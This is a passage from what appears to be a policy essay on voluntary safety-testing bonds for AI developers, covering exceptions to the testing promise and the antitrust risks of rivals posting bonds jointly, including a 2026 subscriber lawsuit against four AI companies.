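The opposite danger is that keeping the promise becomes harmful. Suppose hackers are exploiting a flaw in widely used software, and a new model could find and repair it. Six weeks of testing might do more harm than good. The arbitrators could be allowed to grant an exception if the developer applied publicly and someone argued the other side. If they refused, the developer could still release the model and lose its deposit. That option is useful when the promise turns out to be a mistake, but it also limits how far anyone can rely on the promise.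 The one-year term gives both sides a regular chance to correct the text.

### Bonds agreed among rivals

A developer would be more willing to post a deposit if its competitors did the same, and in experiments, deposits worked best when everyone had to join. But an agreement among competitors to delay their products could violate antitrust law.

Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a California federal court on September 18, 2026. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the complaint focuses on September 12, when Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly responded in agreement. The plaintiffs say this amounted to an illegal deal that reduces the value of their subscriptions. They do not object to a company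 slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

A bond that one developer posts alone should therefore be safe from this kind of claim. A bond that takes effect only when rivals post theirs would be riskier than the public statements in the lawsuit, because the plaintiffs would have a signed agreement that penalized any member for releasing a product early. Price-fixing cartels have similarly used deposits to punish members that cut prices.

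A good purpose may not be a sufficient defense under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding among engineers, rejecting the argument that price competition would lead to unsafe work. An expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) said the decision arguably prevents agencies and courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. Another thought ordinary antitrust analysis could handle legitimate cooperation. Most of the experts the Chamber consulted opposed a formal exemption but thought official guidance would be useful.

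Congress and the administration seem unlikely to grant an antitrust exemption soon. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) describes one attempt, but Senator Josh Hawley has said there is "no world" in which he would support one. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and exemptions (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The administration has dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging," meaning an effort to keep out competitors (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). However, another senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them (Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

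Developers may not need an antitrust exemption for a testing bond. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. A standards body could write the list of tests, and each developer could then decide separately whether to post a deposit. This would be easier to defend than an agreement about the pace of development, because a developer that finished its tests quickly could release its model at once. But no developer could be sure that its rivals would also post deposits, so each would still worry about losing sales to a company that hadn't.

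A law requiring every large developer to post the same bond would remove that worry without any agreement among them. Until such a law passes, developers that want a joint bond could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a planned arrangement. A favorable letter would not stop private plaintiffs, such as the subscribers, from suing.
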